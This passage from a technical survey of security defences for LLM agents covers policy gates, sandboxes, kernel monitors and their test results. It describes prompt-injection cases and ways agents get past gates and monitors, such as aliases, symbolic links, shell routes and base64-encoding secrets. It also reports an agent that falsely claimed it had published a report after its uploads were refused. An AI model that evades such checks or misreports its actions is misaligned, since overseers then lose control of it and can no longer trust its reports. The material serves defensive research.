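which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Otherwise it is an expansion. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. In effect, the solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. Progent applies narrowings, like the one in step 3, automatically. Expansions, like those in steps 2 and 4, need approval.

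The solver finds every expansion, but it cannot determine which ones are malicious. The helpful change in step 2 and the harmful one in step 4 are both expansions that came from the text of an email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could make the update mechanism relax its restrictions. The solver keeps this from happening unnoticed, but the protection still depends on harmful expansions being rejected at the approval step.

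Progent also tries to limit the policy model's exposure to hostile text. Before seeing a call's result, the model decides whether the call could justify any policy change. It reads the result only if the answer is yes.

An organisation can add fixed rules that stay in force across all tasks. Progent consults these first and uses the task's own rules only if the fixed ones neither allow nor forbid the call. A task policy therefore cannot permit something that a fixed rule forbids, but it also cannot restrict something that a fixed rule allows. (The paper claims that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules alone. This does not follow from its algorithm, because the task's rules can allow calls on which the fixed rules are silent.)

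### Attack and task-success rates with Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios. Both test prompt injections placed in the data that tools return. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy model:

| Test and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
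|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy kept unchanged | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, all changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, careful human review | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, all changes approved automatically | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many harmless tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence removed tools that seemed irrelevant but did not check the arguments of tool calls. It reduced task success more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks.

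Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker controls. For the 1.0% figure, Shi and colleagues had every expansion approved automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not produce that result. For the 0% figure, they assumed a reviewer who would reject any malicious recipient, so it shows what ideal review could achieve rather than what ordinary users would.

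Attackers who knew about the update mechanism and tried to manipulate it did only slightly better. In ASB, most of the remaining successful attacks used attack tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones can be harder to trick. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% with Progent. The tests left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because a policy that allows hotel bookings cannot prevent them. Progent also does not check the text of the agent's answers, which may mislead the user without any tool call.

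### Rules that depend on where data came from

An agent might copy a scan of Alice's passport from a protected folder to `/tmp/picture.png` and then upload the copy. Each call may look harmless on its own, and the new path doesn't show where the file came from. To refuse the upload, the policy check needs a record of earlier calls.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that uses mandatory access control, in which the system imposes rules that the programs it controls cannot change. SEAgent builds a graph of each task, in which the nodes are the user, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows show information passed between them.

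SEAgent attaches labels to the nodes. A tool's labels record:

- whether it acts on local data, outside services or physical devices
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its results are trustworthy
- whether its results contain personal data

A policy describes a path through the graph, sets conditions on the labels, and chooses whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. For example, one policy refuses a call if

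1. information has flowed from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content, and
2. the new call would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity.

This stops a web page from making the agent change an important file, whatever path the page suggests. It can also stop a legitimate request with the same flow, such as copying prices from a website into Alice's accounts, unless a more specific policy allows it.

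Tracking where data came from matters even when the agent calls the right tools in the right order. In a test of another defence, CaMeL, a homeowner asked an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker added a different ID to the message. CaMeL read the message and then granted access, as planned, but it granted access to the attacker.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each request. Otherwise, an earlier web search could make an unrelated request for a photo look like an attack. When a new request depends on an earlier one, a memory component retrieves the relevant information and restores its place in the graph.

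Ji and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their tests succeeded against SEAgent, including those from AgentDojo and a similar collection, InjecAgent. SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's tools from one another, reduced task success by up to 34%. Ji's team wrote the policies specifically for the types of attack they tested, so other attacks could still get through. SEAgent allows any call that matches no policy, whereas Progent blocks it.

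### How Tether follows copied files

SEAgent's graph records calls to tools. If the tool is a shell, which runs any command the agent types, one call can copy files, start programs and contact websites. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, handle this by running each command provisionally and checking what it does before its effects become permanent:

1. Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files.
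2. It records the command's system calls, while a local proxy holds back requests to the network.
3. It translates these records into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading.
4. It checks each action against the policy. If all pass, Tether saves the changes and sends the requests. If not, it discards them.

Tether gives each file a confidentiality label. From least to most restrictive, the labels in its tests are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The agent's working memory has a label T, which starts as Public. Leaving aside the labels that folders can add, the main rules for updating the labels are:

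- When the agent reads file f, T becomes max(T, label of f).
- When the agent writes to file f, the label of f becomes max(label of f, T).
- When a command copies f to g, the label of g becomes the label of f.

Here, max means the more restrictive of the two labels. Copying doesn't change T because the file's contents don't pass through the model. If copying raised T, an agent that moved one secret file could no longer upload anything.

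The policy allows an upload of f to an outside site only if max(T, label of f) is Public. In the paper's example, an agent works with a public status report and a sensitive list of a company's servers:

| Step | Report's label afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the server list over the report | Sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Refused |

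The two upload commands are identical, so a gate that checks only the current command would treat them the same way. The label also persists through any number of intermediate copies. A user can label whole folders, so the same rule would stop the upload of Alice's passport scan.

Tether cannot determine exactly how a program uses what it reads. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. This avoids missing real flows but sometimes blocks harmless work.

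### What Tether caught and missed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Some runs contained only an ordinary task, while others also contained a hidden harmful one. For comparison, they tested an open-source version of Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews actions. The reviewing model was Claude Sonnet 5:

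| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it could not detect them from the command line. But when it used Tether's policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did.

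Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved websites that the task had not listed. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct. In the other 17, the agent had usually opened secret files while searching a large folder, and Tether then blocked its later actions.

The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, so it leaves out runs that used databases or background programs. Tether can block such operations altogether but cannot yet follow data through them. The researchers also refined their policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so both rates may be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

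Some attacks leave no trace in the flow of data, such as when an agent with permission to edit a program deliberately inserts a flaw. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22.1% of runs in LinuxArena and 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. A language model may recognise such a flaw, so it can be a useful additional check.

### What a gate can know from a command

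Jing studied a gate that allows a command, refuses it or asks for approval before it runs. A separate program first turns the command into a structured description that includes the operation, the files it affects and the folders where those files really are. This program follows symbolic links, so it would catch the false `cat.png` that gets past Progent's pattern.

The gate gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table. But one author wrote both the rules and the cases, so the cases may overlook the same problems as the rules. To look for such gaps, Jing made 50 deliberate changes to the gate's logic, and the tests detected 46 of them. One problem the tests missed was the absence of `su`, a command for switching to another user's account, from the list of privileged tools.

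A tougher test used 216 commands adapted from an earlier Windows study. The gate allowed 43, asked about 41 and refused 132. Thirty of the allowed commands should not have passed:

| Reason for the wrong answer | Commands |
|---|---|
| The attack was inside a script or document, but the test supplied only a command that referred to it | 11 |
| The Windows rule protected a file by its name, while the Linux gate protects files by location | 10 |
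| The translation from Windows moved a protected file into the folder where the agent may write | 9 |

Jing counts only the middle group as possible faults in the gate and warns against turning the 30 into an error rate. That seems fair for the translation mistakes. But the 11 cases with missing content also show a practical limit, because a real gate that receives only `bash convert.sh` has no information about what the script does.

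Other errors came from misreading commands. One command with broken syntax produced an empty list of files, so the gate found nothing to refuse and allowed it. In another case, a stray space in a quoted path hid the target of a command that deletes a whole folder. The gate had been sending every command without a recognisable target to a person. After Jing relaxed that rule, the gate allowed the deletion, and the rule needed another exception.

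Even when the gate parses a command correctly, it can miss an earlier statement that changes which program a later name refers to, because it checks each statement separately. It also checks only for effects on files, so it does not detect when a command sends data over the network.

Jing also ran 65 short scripts with and without the gate, this time giving the gate each script's full text. Without the gate, 25 scripts had effects that the policy forbids. With it, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When Jing gave an equivalent policy to AppArmor, a Linux security module that restricts programs by file path, it failed to prevent eight of the 25 effects. For example, it could not let a program write to a folder without also letting it destroy the folder.

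### Typed tools and a general shell

A typed tool has a fixed name and named arguments, each of a stated type, so the gate can read the destination of `convert_image(input, output)` directly from the `output` argument. In a shell, the same conversion can involve variables, wildcards, several programs joined together or a script stored elsewhere. For the hardest of these, Jing's gate reports that it cannot decide.

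Jing's gate also accepts typed requests, which avoid the need to parse shell commands. Even then, two parts of the system interpreted one field differently, and the gate returned opposite results for the same request depending on how it arrived. Developers therefore need to define each argument precisely and test that every component uses the same definition.

An agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes poses a similar problem. A rule about clicks at certain coordinates is of little use, because the button there may save a draft or delete an account. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the HTTP messages the browser sends, which show more clearly what the click would do.

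A typed call still describes only what the agent requests. If the PNG decoder inside the image converter is malicious, it can copy Alice's keys during a conversion that the policy correctly allowed.

### Who writes the rules

The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer, only a user who describes a new task each time. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. A suitable policy would let the agent:

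- open issue 745
- write in its comment box
- do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session

If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Clearing the context and starting again with a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps the context, it still contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written, when the new policy is written.

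Policies written by hand avoid that risk but take much more work. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, and each task needs its own labels and permitted websites. The team developed it by repeatedly asking a language model for changes and testing the results. They compare the problem to SELinux, a Linux access control system whose practical policies took about five years to develop.

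Formal checks can find some of the mistakes. Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove seven properties of their policy. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context if none is there at the start. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step and would reject a faulty proof.

These proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into actions correctly, but early versions did not. They missed hard links, for example, which give one file a second name. An AI attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of fixes. The proofs also cover only the properties someone thought to state. If Alice forgets to label her passport folder, a correct proof about sensitive files does not cover it.

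### The cost of asking for approval

A policy check that refers difficult cases to a person must do so rarely enough that people read the requests. Progent limits requests by requiring approval only for policy expansions, which made up 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests. That figure does not measure how often real users would make the right decision.

Badly designed gates can request approval far more often than necessary. In Jing's test with 65 scripts, the gate requested approval 532 times. All of these requests came from comments and standard code around the commands, and none concerned a real action. Treating each request as a refusal would have blocked all eight harmless scripts without stopping any more attacks. Removing that text before the check solved the problem.

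When attacks are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and a monitor performs as Tether did in its tests. It would catch that attack but also stop about 46 of the 999 harmless runs (999 × 74 ÷ 1,590). If each stop led to a question, about 98% of the questions would concern harmless runs.

Remembering answers also reduces the number of questions, but attackers can exploit old approvals, so NVIDIA wants users to approve each exception separately. SEAgent lets users choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent rule that takes priority over more general ones. Jing's gate instead makes each approval valid only once, for the exact command, its arguments and the identity of the files. An attacker cannot reuse the approval for a different action, but users have to approve the same task again each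 time they repeat it.

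## Combining call policies with confinement

Combining a call policy with a sandbox lets the system use each approved request to set the limits on the code that carries it out. A gate that only approves calls to `convert_image` can't control what the converter's code does next. A sandbox alone can restrict that code, but it has to allow every file the converter might ever need because it has no information about which picture Alice wants to convert.

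### What a gate and a sandbox can check

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, compare the information available to each layer:

| Action | What the gate can check | What the sandbox can check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the request | The file that the path really leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the request | Whether that part of the file system is writable |
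| Send a web request | The name of the service and the content | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections the command tries to use |

In one test, an attack wrote to a protected file through an alias, a second path that leads to the same file. The gate approved the call because the alias did not look like a protected path, and the file changed. With the sandbox in place, the write failed because the protection applied to the file itself.

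A gate can also miss undocumented effects, because, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns, tool descriptions may leave out hidden capabilities and side effects.

Some products already use both layers. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a coding agent that puts each tool call through a policy check and an approval check before running it in a sandbox.

### Converting one picture under all the layers

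Suppose Alice asks her agent to convert `beach.png`. The model requests `convert_image`, with an input path in her picture folder and an output path in her folder of converted pictures. The host application could run a small trusted program, here called a broker, that handles Alice's real files so that the tool server never has to. One conversion would then take six steps:

1. The gate compares both paths with a rule like the one in Progent's language and refuses the call if either path does not match.
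2. The broker opens the input file, refusing any path that contains a symbolic link, and copies the picture into a new folder as `in.png`. It also creates an empty file there named `out.jpg`.
3. The broker starts a fresh copy of the tool server under Landlock rules and a seccomp filter. It passes on the call with the two new file names in place of Alice's paths.
4. The server runs its PNG decoder as a WebAssembly module and, as RLBox would require, checks the returned width, height and amount of data before using them.
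5. The broker treats the result as untrusted. It checks the size of `out.jpg` and tells the model only whether the conversion worked. It discards any other text from the server, because that text could contain a prompt injection.
6. The broker ends the server and every process the server started. It moves the picture to Alice's output folder, unless a file with that name already exists, and deletes the temporary folder. The next conversion needs a new check.

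*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states the limits of a sandbox as sets. In the same notation, the limits in step 3 are

reads(P) ⊆ {in.png} ∪ L

writes(P) ⊆ {out.jpg}

net(P) = ∅

where P is the server together with every process it starts, and L is the set of program files and libraries it needs. Landlock can enforce the two file rules. A separate network namespace with no outside connection can enforce the third. The seccomp filter covers operations that Landlock leaves open, such as changing the permissions on Alice's login keys.

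The broker needs a new process for each call because Landlock's rules are permanent.

Isolating the decoder's memory adds less protection here than it would in a long-running server, because this process holds only one picture and no access keys. Isolation matters much more if a server handles several users' pictures in the same process. For a decoder that cannot be compiled to WebAssembly, BinWrap offers a similar boundary, but only on an old version of Node.js.

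### Four attacks on the converter

The table shows what each layer should do against four attacks. Its entries are inferred from how the mechanisms work, because nobody seems to have tested this exact combination.

| Attack | Gate | File and network limits | Decoder isolation | Broker's checks on the result | Ending the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text asks the agent to save the result over `thesis.docx` | Stops it | No help | No help | Stop it, because the file already exists | No help |
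| A malicious server tries to send Alice's login keys to its author | No help | Stop it | No help | Keep the server's text from the model | Stops anything left running |
| A crafted PNG overflows the decoder | No help | Limit the damage if the decoder escapes | Keeps the damage inside the decoder | Reject an oversized result | Removes the hijacked process |
| Injected text asks the agent to save `blank.png` as `beach.jpg` | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |

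The file limits don't help against the first attack because the broker derives them from the approved request. If the gate wrongly approves a path, the sandbox will allow it too. Some limits should therefore stay the same for every call. For example, the broker itself could run under a Landlock rule that lets it write only to the temporary and output folders.

The request to the malicious server is legitimate, so the gate allows it. The server cannot open the keys or connect to the network, but it can still return a false picture, or a JPEG designed to exploit the program that Alice uses to view it. The host must also block the package's installation scripts from accessing Alice's files.

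If the overflow only crashes the decoder, Alice loses one conversion. If the attacker gains control of the decoder, they can produce a false picture, but would need further flaws to reach the server's memory and then Alice's files.

Every layer permits the fourth attack. Both paths match the rule, the server carries out the request as written, and no file named `beach.jpg` exists yet. Alice's original picture survives because the server had only a copy of the input.

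### When the host sends data for the sandbox

The converter needs no network access, but many tools do. A host can keep the sandbox offline and send approved requests on its behalf. Singh and Srinivasa tested this arrangement with a coding agent that ran on a local open-weight model. Some tasks required the agent to upload a report to an approved service, and the attacks tried to send a secret or change a protected file. In the table, the first figures come from a small set of tasks and the second from a larger set:

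| Controls | Attack runs with harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14; 12 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| Gate only | 2 of 14; 6 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14; 0 of 36 | 6 of 8; 12 of 24 |
| Both, with the host sending approved requests | 2 of 14; 4 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a search for lines from secret files | 0 of 14; 2 of 36 | 8 of 8; 24 of 24 |

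The sandbox alone prevented all the harm the researchers looked for, but it also blocked every upload that the harmless tasks required. When the host sent requests on the sandbox's behalf, the uploads worked again, but attacks that sent secrets to the approved service also succeeded. The gate that checked these requests could have read their content, but its rule checked only the destination.

In the last configuration, the host refused any request that contained a complete line from a secret file. In the larger test, the agent got past this check by sending a secret value without the name that preceded it in the file. The check also missed secrets that the agent had encoded as base64.

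A stricter rule allowed only four exact messages. In a further test, it blocked both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because they contained a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. Singh and Srinivasa then changed the rule to accept equivalent ways of writing each message, and the new rule allowed both harmless uploads while still blocking both attacks. After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed that it had published the report, so the host's record of what was sent is more reliable than the agent's account.

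These tests were small and used one model, tasks written by the researchers and attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Even 0 harmful runs out of 14 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19% on such tasks. Some refusals credited to the sandbox came from checks that the test software ran before the call reached the sandbox. The leaks still show that adding a sandbox does not make a lax gate safe if the host carries data around the sandbox.

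### Where the check can sit

A check can run inside the agent's process, in a separate proxy or in the kernel:

| Place | What the check can see | How code can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Tool requests and the conversation behind them | Skip or alter the check, or act without calling a tool |
| Proxy | Requests that pass through the proxy | Use another route, such as a shell |
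| Kernel | System calls from every process | Exploit a kernel bug, or do harm through permitted calls |

A check in the agent's process is the easiest to build and has the most context. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways for code in the same process to defeat the check: avoid loading the safety library, replace the library's checking function, or change its answer from "refuse" to "allow". All three require an attacker to run code in the agent's process, which a prompt injection alone does not make possible.

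*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a hook that compares shell commands with a list of forbidden patterns. Even without tampering with the hook, an agent can avoid it by making system calls outside the shell tool.

A proxy in its own process is harder to tamper with, provided the agent cannot change the proxy's settings or start tool servers directly. But it covers only the traffic that passes through it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that three command-line agents checked paths in one tool but not in another, so the shell could complete a write that the file tool had refused. An MCP proxy has the same weakness if the agent also has its own shell.

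*AgentBouncer* (2026) covers more routes. Like Sandlock, it combines a system-call monitor with a proxy that decrypts web traffic, but a language model makes the decisions. The model can read each web request but receives only the host and port for other network connections.

Kernel checks cover scripts and child processes as well as direct tool calls, but it is hard to infer a task's purpose from system calls. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a large gap between the policies people write and the system calls that carry out an action. *ContractWarden* (2026) treats tools such as Progent and AgentBound as a complement to kernel checks because their rules can refer to what an agent is doing.

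### How ActPlane puts an agent's rules into the kernel

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate written instructions into rules that the kernel enforces. They found 1,361 policies in the coding-agent instruction files of 64 software projects. Of these, 607 (45%) concerned events that ActPlane can check, such as running a program or deleting a file.

A rule for Alice's picture folder might look like this:

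```
source AGENT = exec "agent"

rule keep-originals:
  block unlink "/home/alice/pictures/**" if AGENT
  because "Do not delete Alice's original pictures."
```

The first line attaches a label to the agent's process. Every process it starts inherits the label, so the rule also applies when the agent runs a script it wrote earlier. As in Tether, labels follow data too, so a rule can refuse network connections from any process that has read a file of passwords. Rules can depend on the order of events. For example, a rule can allow a commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit.

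ActPlane can respond to a violation in three ways. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process afterwards, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. The first two differ because of where programs attach in the kernel. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) explains that programs attached to security hooks run before an operation and can refuse it, while those attached to tracepoints run afterwards. So a rule has to use `block` to keep a passport scan from leaving the machine.

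The agent can add rules while it works but cannot weaken rules that the host loaded before it started. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore make the agent's added rules useless, but the host's rules still apply.

To compare ActPlane with other monitors, the team took 38 rules from the projects and had a language model write five recorded runs for each. Three runs broke the rule and two obeyed it. A monitor handled a violation correctly only if the agent went on to comply:

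| Monitor | Violations corrected, of 114 | Obedient runs handled wrongly, of 76 | All runs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews tool calls | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns for tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations overall. Its advantage over the three tool-call monitors came mainly from violations hidden in scripts and other programs, of which the monitors caught very few. Explaining each refusal helped the agent find an acceptable way to continue.

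The overall score is a poor measure of protection against a hostile agent. Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but it scored badly because the agent often failed to correct itself afterwards. An attacker would not cooperate either, so the detection rate matters more. ActPlane missed more than a fifth of the violations, and the 18 runs it handled wrongly amount to nearly a quarter of the obedient ones.

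The results also call for caution because Zheng and colleagues built this benchmark themselves and used the same model as agent and judge. Human reviewers checked the doubtful judgements and 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. Detection rose to 94.7% after the team showed the translating model the missed violations and let it revise its rules, but they measured this on the same runs.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks from an outside benchmark. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%), using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The unsafe requests in this benchmark are explicit, so rules written in advance can cover them. The result may not carry over to injections that arrive during a task.

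### How Governed MCP checks calls in an experimental kernel

Son's Governed MCP puts the whole gate into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run there as WebAssembly programs, so they cannot read or change the gate's memory. Each tool call passes six checks:

1. The arguments have the form that the tool requires.
2. The agent's trust level permits the tool.
3. The agent has not exceeded its rate limit.
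4. The arguments contain no known pattern of prompt injection.
5. A language model does not rate the call as dangerous with more than 90% confidence.
6. The call satisfies 12 fixed rules.

If the model is unavailable, the gate refuses every call. If the model classifies a call as dangerous with only 70% to 90% confidence, the gate records a warning and lets the call continue to the last check.

Son tested the gate on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous. It caught 30 of these and wrongly refused nine of the 64 harmless calls. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was

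F1 = 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 9 + 7) ≈ 0.789

Without the language model, the gate caught only ten dangerous calls, and F1 fell to 0.357. That score implies nine false alarms, the same number as with the model, so the hand-written rules seem to have caused all of them. Adding the model let the gate catch 20 more dangerous calls.

Putting a monitor model in the kernel protects it from tampering, but attackers can still mislead it. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that the model still reads the text of the action it judges, which an attacker may have influenced. In one case, the model judged a dangerous call harmless and let it through. The call was a short loop that renamed every file in a web server's folder, hiding them all from view.

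The gate also does not cover six system calls that can reach data or send messages, though WebAssembly functions and MCP tools pass through it if they have side effects. An early version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the gate, but the July 2026 revision withdraws this claim and counts 59 paths.

The evidence for Governed MCP comes from a single developer, who also wrote and labelled the 101 test calls. No outside team has tried to break the system. So far, it shows that such a gate can be built, but it is hard to adopt for ordinary tool servers because it uses a new operating system.

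### Permissions that outlive their purpose

An agent may need a file for one step of a task and keep access to it until the end. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws such permissions. In the paper's main example, a coding agent changes a timeout setting in one file and briefly needs a second file:

1. A contract for the task lists the files available from the start. It names the second file as available on request.
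2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues handles, references that each allow one kind of access to one file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The monitor runs the tests. When they pass, it closes the permission. A claim by the model that the step is finished has no effect.
5. PORTICO removes the handles from the tools it offers the agent and refuses any further use of them.

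A handle h that allows access of kind e_h to file r_h therefore permits access e to file r at time t only if

r = r_h, e = e_h and t < the time at which h closes

A request can also pass the check just before the permission closes and take effect just after. To prevent this, a system that runs calls in parallel has to check the handle again immediately before the request takes effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. Both completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent tried to reread a file after its step had ended, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases with a live model, covering file writes, version control and network connections, PORTICO blocked every late action and the other version blocked none.

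The two designs should produce this clean split, so it mainly confirms that PORTICO's revocation works. The tests used only a few cases, which the author constructed for the purpose, and they do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

PORTICO also completed fewer runs than a fixed list of permissions on tasks that needed extra files (161 of 185, compared with 180). In a supplementary test on real software projects, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some runs failed because a permission closed too early or the model did not request a new one.

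Santos-Grueiro limits the guarantee to calls that pass through the monitor. If the agent has started a background program that already has the file open, withdrawing the handle does not close the file. The broker in the image example therefore ends the tool server and all its child processes. Neither method removes information the model has already received.

### Checking a path before using it

Suppose the gate approves `beach.png`, and another program then replaces it with a symbolic link to Alice's passport scan. If the server then opens the path, it gets the passport scan, even though the gate's decision was correct at the time. A Landlock rule that limits the server to the picture folder would prevent this, but it would not help if the attacker swapped in another picture from the same folder.

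The broker avoids most of this problem by opening the file once and copying from the open file, so later changes to the path don't affect what the server receives. A hard link could still expose a private file, so the broker could refuse files that have more than one name.

The broker must handle the output with the same care. If it first checks that `beach.jpg` does not exist and then moves the result there, another program can create the file in between. Linux can do the check and the move in one system call, which fails if the name is already in use.

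Governed MCP excludes such races from its threat model. They can also occur between an agent's own tool calls, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes. An agent may check something with one tool, then act on it with another after it has changed. The paper proposes replacing such pairs with a single tool that performs both steps, so that the model doesn't run between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the problem.

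### The semantic gap

ActPlane's developers use "semantic gap" to mean the difficulty of turning written instructions into rules about system calls. Better translation can narrow that gap, but it doesn't help against the blank-picture attack, where any rule that blocks the harmful action also blocks the wanted one.

The broker could also compare the converted picture with the input and reject a result that looks completely different. This would catch a malicious server that returns blank pictures, but not an injected request that names `blank.png` as the input. To catch that, the gate would need a rule based on Alice's own request, such as allowing only `beach.png` for this task. If Alice asked for "the best picture from the beach", the gate could not get such a rule from her request, because it doesn't identify a file.

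Data that leaves through a permitted channel raises the same difficulty. *LACUNA* (2026) observes that policies based on a list of resources cannot control how information flows inside a permitted operation. Labels like those in Tether can stop a secret file from leaving, but they cannot be used to check whether a public report is accurate. Singh and Srinivasa's list of exact messages avoided the problem only because the task had one fixed message to send, so the same rule would not work for an agent that writes its own summaries.

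A model or a person can judge purpose to some extent, but both make mistakes, so it helps to make permitted actions reversible. In the image example, the server never touches the originals and the broker never overwrites a file, so Alice can recover from a wrong conversion by running it again. A sent e-mail or a completed payment cannot be reversed this way.

### The cost of each call

The time for one conversion in the example is roughly

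T = T_gate + T_copy + T_start + n × t + T_convert + T_result

The first three terms are the times for checking the arguments, copying the picture and starting the server. The server makes n system calls, and kernel checks add time t to each. T_convert includes the slowdown from isolating the decoder, and T_result covers checking the output and cleaning up.

The time the gate adds to a call depends mostly on whether it uses a language model. Governed MCP's other checks and its log entry took 11.3 microseconds per call. The model took about 358 milliseconds, more than 30,000 times as long, when Son measured it on an ordinary operating system. In Anima OS itself, with different test calls, the model took about 2.6 seconds.

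Kernel checks take much less time. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane raised the median time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. At that rate, a server that opens 200 files as it starts would take about 2.6 milliseconds longer. With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and the compilation of a Linux kernel by 6.5%. No rule fired in these tests, so the results exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

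Adding these figures to those for Sandlock, RLBox or BinWrap would be wrong. Each percentage is relative to whatever the researchers timed, so 10% of a 20-millisecond decoding step is 2 milliseconds, while 10% of a three-second agent turn is 300 milliseconds. Some overhead occurs once per server, and some occurs with every call or file. Two layers may also compete for the same processor or duplicate work, as when Landlock and ActPlane both check the same file. The machines, workloads and software versions differ too.

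A developer therefore has to time the whole conversion with every layer on, then remove one layer at a time to see how much time each one adds. The test should include refused calls and harmless tasks that fail, because a wrongly refused call can require another full response from the model, which usually takes far longer than any of the kernel's checks.
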